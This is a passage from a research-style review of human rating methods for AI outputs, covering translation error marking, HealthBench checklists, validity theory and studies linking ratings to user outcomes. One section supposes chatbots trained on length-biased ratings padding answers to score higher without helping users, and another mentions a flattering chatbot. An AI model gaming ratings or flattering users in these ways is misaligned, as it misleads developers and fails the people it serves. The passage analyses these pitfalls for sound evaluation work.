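| Best and worst of four texts | 38 | 153 | €1,170 |
| Pairwise comparison | 61 | 187 | €2,297 |

GPT-4 came first with all four methods, but the order of the other three models depended on the method. GPT-4's individual answers were rarely the favourites, but it won because its worse answer was much better than the other models' worse answers. Judging only each model's best output would have hidden this advantage.

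The projected costs are weak evidence about comparing good outputs. Popp and colleagues chose texts that ranged from clear to nonsensical, so raters using a five-point scale had large differences to detect. Outputs near the ceiling differ less, so comparing them on the same scale would take far more raters. The projections are also based on results from only five people per method, which Popp and colleagues say is too few for meaningful comparisons between models.

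The time per rater is more reliable, and it will grow quickly with more texts, since eight texts make 28 pairs and 50 would make 1,225. Raters can avoid some of that work by picking the best and worst of four texts, which settles five of the six pairs in two choices. But good texts are often similar, and two people in the pairwise group said that texts in a similar style were harder and slower to compare.

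### When raters want different things

When raters split 50–50 between two outputs, individual raters may still find one better than the other. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected an unusually large number of judgements of answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Its dataset, Infinity-Chat, includes 750 answers with 25 absolute ratings each, from 1 to 5, and 500 pairs of answers with 25 comparisons each.

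People often disagreed about which answer was better, even when the average ratings were similar. Half of the raters might love a playful metaphor and dislike a solemn one, while the other half feel the reverse. The two metaphors would have similar averages, but hardly anyone would consider them interchangeable. A developer who looked at the individual ratings instead of a single ranking could see this split and offer users a choice of style.

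Even 25 comparisons give only a rough estimate of people's preference within one pair. If 15 of 25 people prefer an answer, the 95% interval for the share who prefer it is about 41% to 79%. The data are better for studying patterns across many pairs. Jiang and colleagues used them to test automated raters, which matched people's judgements less well when answers were of similar quality. They did not test whether absolute ratings or comparisons separate answers better, though their dataset would be a good starting point for such a test.

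### Longer scales

Lengthening a scale to relieve a ceiling does not necessarily help raters see finer differences. The 12 students in the study by Li and colleagues were about equally consistent on all three scales. The reliability of the panel's average was 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on 0–10 and 0.953 on 0–100. Working backwards with the formula for averaging several raters, the reliability of a single student was about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63, respectively.

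The students could use fractions on every scale, so someone who thought an item fell between 4 and 5 could give it a 4.5. The experiment tested the range of numbers, not how many scores were available, and therefore does not show what would happen if a developer replaced five whole-number choices with 100. The items also included toxic text and false answers, so the results are weak evidence about differences between outputs that are all good.

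Li and colleagues were mainly interested in how well AI raters matched people. Agreement between the two groups' average ratings was highest on the 0–5 scale (0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805). These results are useful to a developer who wants an AI system to imitate a human panel, but, like agreement between people, they don't show which scale best separates good outputs.

### Marking specific errors

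Another way to separate good outputs is to ask raters what is wrong with each one. Machine translation researchers began doing this after overall scores became hard to trust. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-examined translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems. They had professional translators highlight each error, up to five per passage, and label its type and severity using a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM).

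A minor error added 1 point to a translation's score, a major error added 5, and a minor punctuation error added only 0.1. A passage too garbled to mark in detail added 25. A translation with one major mistranslation, two awkward phrases and a misplaced comma would therefore score 5 + 2 + 0.1 = 7.1, and a perfect one would score 0. Two translations that both seem excellent can still get different scores because of a few small errors.

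The new rankings differed sharply from the conference's own. For Chinese to English, crowd workers had ranked a human translation last of nine entries, but it came second of ten on error scores, behind only another human translation. A system from the company DiDi fell from second to ninth.

However, Freitag and colleagues changed the raters as well as the method. They also had crowd workers and professional translators give overall scores on the same 0-to-6 scale, which helps to separate the effect of the raters from that of the method. The table shows some of the results for English to German.

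| Translation | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals' error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human P | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT (machine) | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Online-A (machine) | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

On the 0–6 scale, the crowd workers' averages for all ten entries lay within 0.46 points of one another, while the professionals' averages covered 1.84 points. Whether the professionals gave overall scores or marked errors, they ranked the human translations first and the machine systems in nearly the same order. Most of the change in ranking therefore came from the raters' expertise rather than from marking errors. The error scores did show what developers needed to fix, which an overall score cannot.

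Freitag and colleagues judged the other methods against the error scores, so their study can't show that the error scores are correct. Professional translators also disagree about errors. *MQM-APE* (2024) reports that agreement between translators in the Freitag study was about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, which was still better than for overall scores.

### Error marking in 2025 and 2026

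Error marking has since become routine in translation research, mostly in a simpler form. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters mark major and minor errors without naming their type, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. WMT began using ESA in 2024, according to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference used ESA in 2025 for all but two of the language pairs that people evaluated, and full MQM for those two. Some research teams also still use full MQM. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), for example, translators followed MQM guidelines adapted from the 2021 study.

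But raters can miss most of the errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared the marks made by WMT's annotators with those made by highly skilled professional translators who used a new procedure. WMT's annotators found only 21% of the errors the professionals marked, while the professionals found 90% of the errors WMT's annotators marked. A separate set of ESA annotations covered 52% of the errors the professionals marked, so ESA itself is not the only reason for the 21% figure. Some of the professionals' extra marks may also be matters of taste. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), an expert reviews a finished set of marks and can delete, change or add to them. This could add missed errors and remove marks that only reflect taste, but it requires a second pass through every text.

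Showing several translations together may help raters notice errors and save time. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators to mark errors in English-to-Japanese translations and score them, with one to four versions on the screen. With three versions instead of one, the average time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points out of 100. Rankings based on part of the data also matched the full ranking slightly better (0.813 compared with 0.802, where 1 is a perfect match).

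Raters still gave each translation its own score, so the method keeps an absolute standard. But the scores were no longer fully independent, because a translation scored slightly lower when shown with a stronger one. Shuffling which translations appear together spreads this effect across systems. WMT may already be moving toward this kind of evaluation, since *Pearmut* (2026) lists the forthcoming report on WMT's 2026 round as *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*.

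Zouhar and colleagues also tested clearer anchors, without showing translations side by side. They replaced the continuous scale with steps of 5 points, described what each range of scores meant, and added a tutorial. The gap between raters' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, but each passage took 11% longer. By their figures, the ranking of systems was no more stable (0.964 before and 0.962 after), although they write that it was. Clearer anchors helped raters agree on scores but didn't help them separate the four systems, which the old scale already did well.

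### Checklists of criteria

Error marking works best when raters can point to a fault in the text. It works less well for omissions, such as a chatbot's failure to ask about a symptom. A checklist covers these by listing in advance what a good answer should contain.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, scores medical advice against criteria that doctors wrote separately for each of 5,000 conversations. The doctors gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful or unhelpful content. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets. The score is the points earned divided by the most an answer could earn.

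Suppose answers to a question about chest pain earn 10 points for advising emergency care, 6 for asking about breathlessness and 4 for using plain language, and lose 8 for suggesting that the user drive to hospital. An answer that advises emergency care and asks about breathlessness, but uses jargon, scores 16 out of 20. One that meets all three positive criteria but tells the user to drive scores 12. A rater judging both on general impression might give each a 5.

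The points let the doctors' priorities affect the score, but the score depends on what the doctors included, so an answer gets no credit for valuable content that nobody thought to list. Checklists also take time to write, and systems can outgrow them, as Hyperscribe's later versions began to do.

Yes-or-no criteria can also be too coarse. In the Fraunhofer study, two of the five people who used them wanted options such as "partly true". A long checklist of specific criteria reduces this problem, because an output that is partly right will usually meet some criteria and miss others.

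### Harder prompts

All of these methods need outputs that differ, and easy prompts may not produce differences. Harder prompts lower the quality of every system's answers, which moves them away from the top cut-off. In the threshold example, lowering both systems' quality by two standard deviations cuts the number of ratings needed per system from about 1,780 to about 270.

Kocmi and colleagues, who organised WMT25, subtitled their report *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. To find harder texts, they used a language model trained to predict translation quality from the source text alone. They kept the documents with the highest predicted difficulty and removed garbled ones by hand. For speech, they discarded the 90% of documents predicted to be easiest and then about two-thirds of the rest by hand, leaving roughly one in 30. They used this method only for news, speech and social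 media, because they had too few texts of other kinds.

Speech was the hardest category for the systems to translate, probably because automatic transcription had introduced errors. A system could therefore do badly by misreading a faulty transcript, even if it would have translated the correct words well. Results for speech are useful when users will supply transcripts, but they are a poor test of how well a system translates clean text.

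For HealthBench, OpenAI also made a harder subset of 1,000 conversations on which the models of the time did badly. When OpenAI published the benchmark in May 2025, the best model scored 60% on the full set and 32% on the harder subset. The lower scores leave more room to measure progress, but choosing prompts by past failures can make newer models look better than they are, because some of the older models' failures were due to chance and a new model of the same quality would not repeat all of them.

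Harder prompts, like the risky conversations sampled in safety testing, do not show how often a system fails in ordinary use, and they can change which system ranks first. If developers report results for both hard and ordinary prompts, readers can see whether an advantage on the hard prompts carries over to the ordinary ones.

### More spread is not more validity

Scores can be spread out without adding any information about quality. Suppose someone tossed a coin for every 5 that systems A and B received and changed it to a 4 on heads. The ceiling rates would fall from 84% and 90% to about 42% and 45%, so the scores would look less compressed. But the gap between the systems would also shrink, and the scores would be worse evidence of quality.

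Scores can also become more informative while their spread shrinks. When Zouhar and colleagues showed raters three translations together instead of one at a time, the gap between the best and worst systems' average scores fell from 22.4 to 18.7 points. Yet raters agreed more closely, and the ranking was slightly more stable.

Repeatable differences can still be the wrong ones, as when raters mistake length for helpfulness. Users may even prefer answers that harm them.

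The weights in an error score raise the same problem. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 points for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with separation of the systems. That is a sensible way to build a test that distinguishes systems, but it does not show that a major error harms a reader five times as much as a minor one. Several clumsy sentences may matter more than one mistranslated word in a novel, while one wrong number may matter more than everything else on a medicine label. A different weight might separate the systems less well and still better measure what the reader needs.

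## What makes a rating valid, and whether outcomes are required

A developer might take a safety rating of 5 to mean that an expert found nothing dangerous in the text, that users could follow the advice without coming to harm, or that the chatbot is safe to release. The evidence may be strong for the first claim and weak for the third, even though the score is the same. Most measurement researchers therefore treat validity as a property of how a score is interpreted or used, not of the score itself.

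*Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* reports that researchers in the first half of the twentieth century thought of validity as a fixed property of a test, which they could measure by comparing its scores with other measures. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) took the newer view in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Some inferences from the same test can therefore be valid and others invalid.

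### Kinds of evidence

**Content** evidence shows that a rating task covers what the claim is about. A safety rating, for example, should cover both the conversations users have and the relevant harms. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get from a broad idea to a score. Researchers first define the idea explicitly, then design the instructions and scoring rules, and only then collect ratings.

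Their example is text that demeans social groups. A definition might list patterns such as comparing a group to animals. A colleague could point out that the list omits slurs, and disabled people could add that calling them "inspirational" is demeaning too. Raters who followed the list perfectly would have missed both.

Wallach and colleagues write that AI researchers often skip the definition and go straight to the instructions. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) gives "helpfulness" as an example of a label that some evaluators treat as self-evident. Without a definition, each rater has to decide whether a short answer that fixes the problem is more helpful than a long one that explains it.

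**Relations with other measures** matter most when no single observation defines the quality being measured. Cronbach and Meehl called such a quality a construct. In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating. But if a researcher claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition. The researcher could answer by showing that high scorers also seem tense to their friends, and that the scores are unrelated to career goals.

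We can also use correlations to estimate upper and lower bounds on how much of a score reflects the construct. If a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and we define creativity as independent of knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a task that requires creativity, Cronbach and Meehl tentatively put the relevant share between 36% (0.60²) and 84% (100% − 16%).

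Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality scores. By the same reasoning, about 46% of the variation in quality scores would be irrelevant, but only if assertiveness had nothing to do with quality.

**Prediction of a criterion** shows whether scores correlate with something else their user cares about. For example, an employer may care about a block-arranging test only because it predicts job performance. Cronbach and Meehl called this predictive validity when the researcher measures the criterion after the test, and concurrent validity when the researcher measures both at about the same time. The term "criterion validity" covers both.

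**Consequences** became prominent forty years later, when Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that researchers should combine the separate types of validity into one concept that also covers the social effects of using a score. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, lists bias and unfairness among those effects. In AI, training on ratings from people who favour long answers will produce longer answers, and users may come to see length as part of helpfulness. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes this kind of feedback, in which how people measure a concept changes how they understand it.

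The measurement theorist Michael Kane offered a practical way to organise this evidence. From the 1990s onwards, he treated validation as an argument in which each step needs its own support. For a helpfulness rating, a developer might argue that the raters applied the rubric correctly, that other raters and prompts would produce similar scores, that high-scoring answers help real users, and that the new version is therefore fit for release. Close agreement between raters helps show that other raters would give similar scores, but it provides almost no support for the claim that high-scoring answers help real users.

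### Validity as cause

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this definition, a thermometer is valid because heat makes the mercury expand, even if nobody has ever compared its readings with anything else.

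The two approaches partly answer different questions. Borsboom and colleagues define what it means for a measure to be valid, while Cronbach, Meehl and Kane focus more on how to justify an interpretation. Hathcoat considers both questions fundamental to validity theory. The approaches also lead to different research. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how an attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes. For AI ratings, this could mean asking raters to think aloud, or changing one feature of an answer at a time to see whether the score changes.

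Their first condition is hard to meet for helpfulness. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) gives helpfulness as an example of rating indeterminacy, since raters may reasonably disagree about how an answer's length affects it. If "helpfulness" is a loose name for several qualities, no single attribute causes the scores. A developer could ask raters to score each quality separately, or tell them who the answer is for, since an answer that suits a beginner may waste an expert's time.

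### Correct scores that separate nothing

Suppose three raters read 100 answers from each of two chatbots. Every answer is harmless, and all 600 safety scores are 5. The scores are correct, but they have no discriminating power because the answers don't differ in safety. The correlation between the scores and harm is also undefined, since neither varies.

These scores are no evidence that the raters were paying attention, since three people who gave every answer a 5 without reading it would have produced the same 600 scores. Planting a few dangerous answers would distinguish an attentive panel from an inattentive one, but the other scores would still show no difference between the chatbots.

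### Scores that separate the wrong thing

Suppose that raters believe they are scoring helpfulness, but their scores rise by one point for every extra 100 words. Chatbot J's answers average 300 words and Chatbot K's average 200, so J's average score is one point higher. With 50 ratings per chatbot and a standard deviation of 0.8, that gap is more than six times its standard error of 0.16. Another panel with the same habit would find it again.

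These ratings have high discriminating power and are good evidence that J writes more, but they are not evidence that J is more helpful. K may solve users' problems more often. A developer could expose the mistake by adding empty sentences to some of K's answers and having a new panel rate them.

The case is harder if longer answers also tend to contain a step that users need, because the ratings would then predict which users succeed. By Borsboom and colleagues' definition, the ratings would still not be a valid measure of helpfulness, because length causes the scores. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) take a more practical view in *Measurement to Meaning*. Following the measurement theorists Lissitz and Samuelsen, they accept that a score that reliably predicts an outcome can be valid for predicting it, even if nobody is sure what the score measures.

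The practical view works as long as the developer only wants to predict success. If the developer starts training chatbots on the scores, the chatbots can score higher by adding words without adding the useful step. The scores would then keep rising but no longer predict success. Anyone who plans to optimise a rating therefore needs to know what causes it as well as what it predicts.

### The argument for outcomes

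The second thought experiment makes it tempting to demand outcome data for every rating. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Developers use ratings to claim that outputs help people or do not harm them.
2. Graders see the output, not its effect.
3. Whether good ratings and good effects go together is an empirical question.
4. Only data on effects can answer that question.

On this argument, ratings gain validity only when someone links them to what later happens to users.

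Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*. They point out that researchers have validated every main method of evaluating chatbots, from automatic metrics to public voting, against human judgement. If people misjudge which conversations lead to good results, all of these methods may share the error. The closest precedent they found is the PARADISE framework, whose developers tested which features of a conversation predicted user satisfaction, which is also a human judgement.

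Chen and colleagues compare the problem to surrogate endpoints in medicine, which are measurements such as blood pressure that researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about. For example, two of the drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, suppressed irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Doctors expected this to save lives, but more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

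The comparison strongly supports the third premise. A plausible link between a good measurement and a good outcome can turn out to be false, even when experts believe in it. The other three premises need qualifying.

### When the judgement is the target

The first premise is not true of every rating. If a developer claims only that readers enjoy a chatbot's jokes, and asks readers how much they enjoyed them, the rating is the outcome. Salaudeen and colleagues treat such cases separately. When researchers measure exactly what they make a claim about, they don't have to show that it predicts something else, but they still have to show that they sampled the right content and that the results carry over to the settings of interest.

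Those remaining requirements can be hard to meet. A crowd worker who reads 200 jokes in an afternoon may enjoy them less than a user who asks for one. A user may also find a chatbot charming on the first day and tiresome after a month. Even perfect evidence that people enjoy a chatbot doesn't show that it benefits them, since a lonely person might enjoy a flattering chatbot every evening and see less of their friends.

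Some claims are only about the text. If a developer claims that a summary doesn't contradict its source, a careful reader can check by comparing the two. Outcome data would be worse evidence, because someone could read a false summary and still happen to make a good decision.

### What experts can know in advance

Users are a partial exception to the second premise, since someone who has run a chatbot's code knows whether it worked. Hired graders rarely see an answer's effects, but they may not need to. If a chatbot tells an adult to take 8 grams of paracetamol a day, twice the usual maximum, a pharmacist can call the answer dangerous without seeing what happens to anyone who follows it, because earlier research has established that such an overdose can cause liver failure.

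A supporter of outcome data can reply that the pharmacist knows only some of what determines whether users benefit. Suppose a chatbot recommends the right treatment, and clinical trials show that the treatment works for 70% of the people who take it. If 90% of users understand the answer and 80% of those follow it, about half of all users benefit (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50). The pharmacist's top score reflects the trials but not how clearly or persuasively the chatbot explained the treatment, so one of two equally accurate chatbots could help more people than the other.

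Expert checks are therefore more conclusive when they find a fault than when they find none. An answer that recommends a lethal dose is unsafe even if the rest of it is correct. To show that an answer is safe, an expert would have to rule out every way it could cause harm, including ways that depend on the reader. For example, accurate advice about fasting might suit most people but harm someone with an eating disorder.

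Experts also need established facts to check against. Many trials have tested drug doses, but there is far less evidence about how hard a chatbot should press a reluctant teenager to talk to an adult, so a clinician who rates that kind of answer is partly predicting its effect.

### Whether indirect evidence can be enough

Cronbach and Meehl give the best reason to doubt the fourth premise. They developed construct validity for cases in which no criterion is good enough to settle whether a test is valid. In those cases, researchers set out how they expect the construct to relate to other constructs and to things people can observe. Cronbach and Meehl called this set of relations a nomological network. Each correct prediction makes the interpretation of the test scores more credible.

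A developer could test the validity of helpfulness ratings without tracking users' outcomes, by checking predictions about how raters should behave. Raters should prefer a complete answer to the same answer with a necessary step removed, and padding should not raise scores. Raters who think aloud should mention whether the answer solves the problem, and people who know the subject should notice errors that others miss. If all of these predictions held, we would have good reason to think that the ratings reflect something about the quality of the answers.

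Salaudeen and colleagues observe that nobody has yet set out an explicit network of this kind for AI. Without one, evaluators can disagree about what a result means. For example, a chatbot that reasons well about physics may reason badly about psychology, and its physics score alone doesn't show how much the two kinds of reasoning have in common.

Indirect evidence must also bear on the claim. Cronbach and Meehl insisted that the theoretical network around a construct must connect to observations. If the claim is that answers benefit people, some observations must concern benefit. A developer who has shown only that raters notice missing steps has not shown that users are better off with a complete answer, however likely that seems.

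The fourth premise is ambiguous about whose effects the data must cover. On a strict reading, the data must come from people who used the rated system. The pharmacist is a counterexample, because drug research justifies the rating before anyone uses the chatbot. A looser reading allows any data that bear on the claim. The pharmacist's rating fits this reading because it depends on earlier data about effects.

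### When outcomes are worse evidence than ratings

Also, a single outcome is often a poor guide to the quality of an answer. A chatbot might correctly urge a user with a suspicious lump to see a doctor, and the user might die of cancer anyway. Another might tell a user with pneumonia to rest at home, and the user might recover. Doctors rating the two answers would rightly prefer the first, while someone who looked only at the outcomes would prefer the second. Good advice should still lead to better results over many users.

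Some outcomes arrive too late to help validate a rating. If a chatbot teaches children to read, its full effect on their education may take a decade to appear, and by then the developer will have replaced it many times. Teachers, parents and other software will also have influenced the children over that time, which makes the chatbot's effect harder to isolate.

It would also be unethical to test for grave harms directly, for example by giving suicidal people an answer that experts consider dangerous to confirm that it is. Observing outcomes without such an experiment is slow, because suicides are rare.

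These objections show that outcome data are often hard to get, but not that ratings can establish a claim about effects without them. A developer who cannot measure deaths can still measure more immediate outcomes, such as whether users understood the advice or phoned a crisis line. When experts consider two answers acceptable but disagree about which is better, researchers can compare them experimentally. They can also investigate incidents after release.

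Clinicians' ratings can justify a precaution even without evidence of outcomes. If three clinicians think an answer could push someone towards suicide, the developer should block it, even though nobody has shown that it would. But high ratings don't prove that the chatbot protects people.

### The narrower claim that survives

A rating can be valid without data on outcomes. Researchers can validate ratings of how much raters enjoyed an output, or of how faithful a summary is to its source, without tracking what happens to anyone afterward. But when developers use ratings as evidence of benefit or harm, they need some data on effects to support each important step from the output to the change in the user's life. Those data can come from earlier research or from other systems if the situations are similar enough.

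A claim needs more support the further it goes beyond what graders saw. Salaudeen and colleagues center their framework on this gap between evidence and claim, and ask for stronger evidence when a mistake could do more harm. An expert's rating of a chatbot's first-aid instructions is close to direct evidence that they match current guidelines. Claiming that the chatbot saves lives would also require evidence that people in an emergency can find, understand and carry out the instructions.

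The word "only" in the original conclusion also makes validity sound like something a rating either has or lacks. Cronbach and Meehl thought researchers should instead state the degree of validity as definitely as possible. A study that links ratings to outcomes can raise or lower that degree, but it can't make the ratings valid for every use. Wallach and colleagues advise researchers to re-examine validity whenever they use a measure in a new context.

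### Choosing a criterion

Someone who accepts the narrower claim still has to choose which outcome to measure. Chen and colleagues studied conversations on a Chinese matchmaking service, where consultants talk to parents who are looking for partners for their adult children. They chose payment as the outcome and tested whether quality scores were associated with a sale. Payment is easy to verify and matters to the company. But parents may pay because a consultant pressured them, and their children may never meet anyone they like. Even a rating that predicted sales perfectly might not be a valid measure of benefit to the families.

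Salaudeen and colleagues mention two common faults in a criterion. Criterion deficiency means that it leaves out something important, and criterion contamination means that something irrelevant affects it. Most criteria used in practice have both faults.

| Use of the system | Possible criterion | What it leaves out | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matchmaking sales | Whether the parents pay | Whether their child finds a partner | Price and family income |
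| Homework help | Score on a test a week later | Skills that the test does not cover | Lessons at school |
| Medical advice | Whether the user seeks the right level of care | Needless worry | Cost and distance of care |
| Coding | Whether the program passes its tests | How easy the program is to maintain | How thorough the tests are |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that even in a randomized trial, an outcome measure may cover only the part of a task that AI makes easier, or may reward fluent and wordy text. If students write essays with a chatbot's help, higher scores may reflect the chatbot's fluency. Researchers would have to test the students without the chatbot to find out whether their own writing had improved.

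If we check a test against a criterion, we can ask for evidence that the criterion is valid, then for evidence that the standard used to check the criterion is valid, and so on. Cronbach and Meehl borrowed the phrase "infinite frustration" for this search for ever more ultimate standards. They also warned that a criterion may be no better than the test. For example, suppose a researcher checks a test of rigidity against psychiatrists' opinions, and one psychiatrist calls a patient rigid for straightening a desk blotter. The test may sample the patient's behaviour just as well as that opinion does.

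A measure can become more trusted than the criterion that first supported it. People originally trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists developed a theory that explained why they worked. We now believe a thermometer over our hand when the two disagree. Expert ratings could in principle become more trusted than a crude outcome such as sales, but they would also need consistent results and a well-tested theory of what makes answers useful.

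When ratings fail to predict an outcome, the ratings may be invalid, but Cronbach and Meehl list two other possible explanations, a wrong theory about how the construct relates to the outcome and a badly designed study. If helpfulness ratings don't predict test scores, the raters may have misjudged the answers, helpful answers may not improve learning, or the test may have been too easy. Repeating the study with the same outcome might not distinguish these explanations. Using several outcomes with different weaknesses would help more, because ratings are unlikely to predict all of them for the wrong reasons.

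## Do ratings predict what happens to users?

To test whether ratings predict outcomes, researchers need ratings and outcomes for the same people, conversations or systems. Few studies of AI have collected both. More often, researchers compare people's approval of an answer with its correctness, which matters to users but is not an effect on them. Other researchers give people a model that does well on standard tests and measure whether they do better than people without it. Such studies can show whether good answers lead to good results, but they may not involve ratings.

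### Expectations and performance

People's ratings of a chatbot depend partly on what they have heard about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people in the United States a chatbot that ran on one of six models, from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Before starting, everyone read a page that named a model and gave scores for its reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of the participants, described a stronger model than the one they were using for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest.

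Participants then used the chatbot to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Before and after the tasks, they rated the chatbot's usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5 and its intelligence from 1 to 7. After each task, they reported whether it had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations. The outcome was the quality of the finished work, which GPT-5 scored from 1 to 5.

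The table shows how strongly three variables were associated with the change in participants' ratings. Each figure is a standardised coefficient, the number of standard deviations the rating change rises when the variable on the left rises by one standard deviation.

| | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
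| Whether the chatbot met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Change in the user's confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

With 162 participants, the 95% intervals for the first row run from about −0.16 to 0.14 and from −0.04 to 0.26, which rules out a strong link between rating changes and performance but not a weak one. GPT-5's scores were also a rough measure of quality. They correlated with human raters' scores at about 0.30, which was no worse than the human raters' agreement with one another. Errors of this size can hide a real relationship.

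The quality of the finished work also depended on the user. A good writer can produce a strong message with a poor chatbot and still be right to rate the chatbot low. Model strength explained only about 7% of the variation in quality, so we would not expect ratings of the chatbot to track the quality of the work closely. A fairer test of whether ratings reflect the model would compare ratings from people who read the same description but used stronger or weaker models.

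The coefficients also describe changes in ratings, while developers usually see only a final rating. Someone who correctly expects an excellent chatbot may rate it 5 both before and after using it, and someone who correctly expects a poor one may rate it 2 both times. Their final ratings would match the chatbots' quality even though neither rating changed.

The link between ratings and exceeded expectations is less surprising than its size suggests, because the two measures partly record the same judgement. Someone who expected a poor chatbot and found it good will probably give it a higher rating and also report that it exceeded their expectations. Morabito and colleagues argue that the measures are distinct because participants answered them at different times and on different scales, but these differences don't remove the overlap.

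The effect of the descriptions is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random. Before using the chatbot, people given a flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 on average, and people given an unflattering one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed over the three tasks, but the researchers report that it did not close. Better models cannot explain the remaining gap, because the researchers deliberately gave the people with flattering descriptions weaker models on average.

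Stronger models improved the quality of the work. The descriptions had no detectable effect on quality, but they did affect how people worked. On the phrase-writing task, people who expected a strong model sent more and shorter messages and submitted text closer to the chatbot's own wording.

Two products of equal quality could therefore get different ratings because one has a more famous name. Morabito and colleagues raise the same concern about public leaderboards, but their participants always believed they knew which model they were using. The effect may be much weaker when people compare answers from two unnamed models.

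### Qualities that went with a sale

Some parts of a rating may predict an outcome when others don't. Chen and colleagues found this when they compared scores for 60 conversations on the matchmaking service with whether the parents paid. Human consultants did the selling in all 60 conversations, 25 of which led to a purchase. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The intervals in the table are approximate and were calculated from the correlations and sample sizes.

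| Quality | Correlation with purchase | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the parents need | 0.37 | 0.13 to 0.57 |
| Pacing, or knowing when to advance or pause | 0.35 | 0.11 to 0.56 |
| Empathy | 0.18 | −0.08 to 0.41 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.16 | −0.10 to 0.39 |
| Handling objections | 0.14 | −0.12 to 0.39 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.14 | −0.12 to 0.38 |
| Remembering the conversation | 0.02 | −0.24 to 0.28 |
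| Weighted total | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.49 |

Only the correlations for needs and pacing remained significant after a correction for testing seven qualities. Both also persisted when the researchers accounted for conversation length. A consultant's memory showed no link with sales, so including it in the total may have weakened the prediction. But the intervals overlap widely, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the best single quality predicted purchases better than the total.

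They then tried giving pacing 40% of the weight and memory none, a scheme they had designed using data from a small pilot. The correlation with purchases rose to 0.35. They also chose weights using three-quarters of the conversations and tested them on the rest. The average correlation across these tests was 0.29, compared with 0.18 for equal weights, but each test used only 15 conversations and the results varied greatly.

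Because a model did the scoring, this is evidence about a rubric, not about human raters. Chen and colleagues argue that a human judge with the same rubric would face the same problem, since the consultant's memory may not matter to buyers. That is plausible, but people might score memory or pacing differently from the model. The researchers had planned to compare the model's scores with those of human experts but had not yet done so.

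The direction of causation is also unclear. A parent who is ready to buy may talk freely about what they want and raise few objections, which makes the consultant's questions and timing look better. In that case, training consultants to score higher on pacing would not produce more sales. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and call their study exploratory.

The researchers deliberately included a much larger share of buyers than the service normally has. Only 319 of the 59,316 conversations in their records, about one in 186, led to a purchase. If buyers' and non-buyers' scores differed by the same amount across all of them, the total score's correlation with purchase would be only about 0.04, because nearly every conversation ended without one. The average scores, 2.82 for buyers and 2.46 for non-buyers, are easier to compare with other studies than the correlation is.

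In the pilot, by contrast, conversations without a sale scored higher than those with one, averaging 2.70 and 2.48 respectively across 14 conversations. However, human consultants made all three sales, and the researchers had picked the human conversations from completed purchases. The ten conversations with an AI seller led to no sales but scored well for memory. The apparent reversal mostly reflected differences between the two kinds of seller, and it disappeared when the researchers looked only at human sellers.

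Some parents who paid seem to have regretted it. In half of a set of successful conversations, Chen and colleagues found signs that the parents' trust had broken down after they paid, and 43% mentioned a refund.

### Programmers' ratings and their speed

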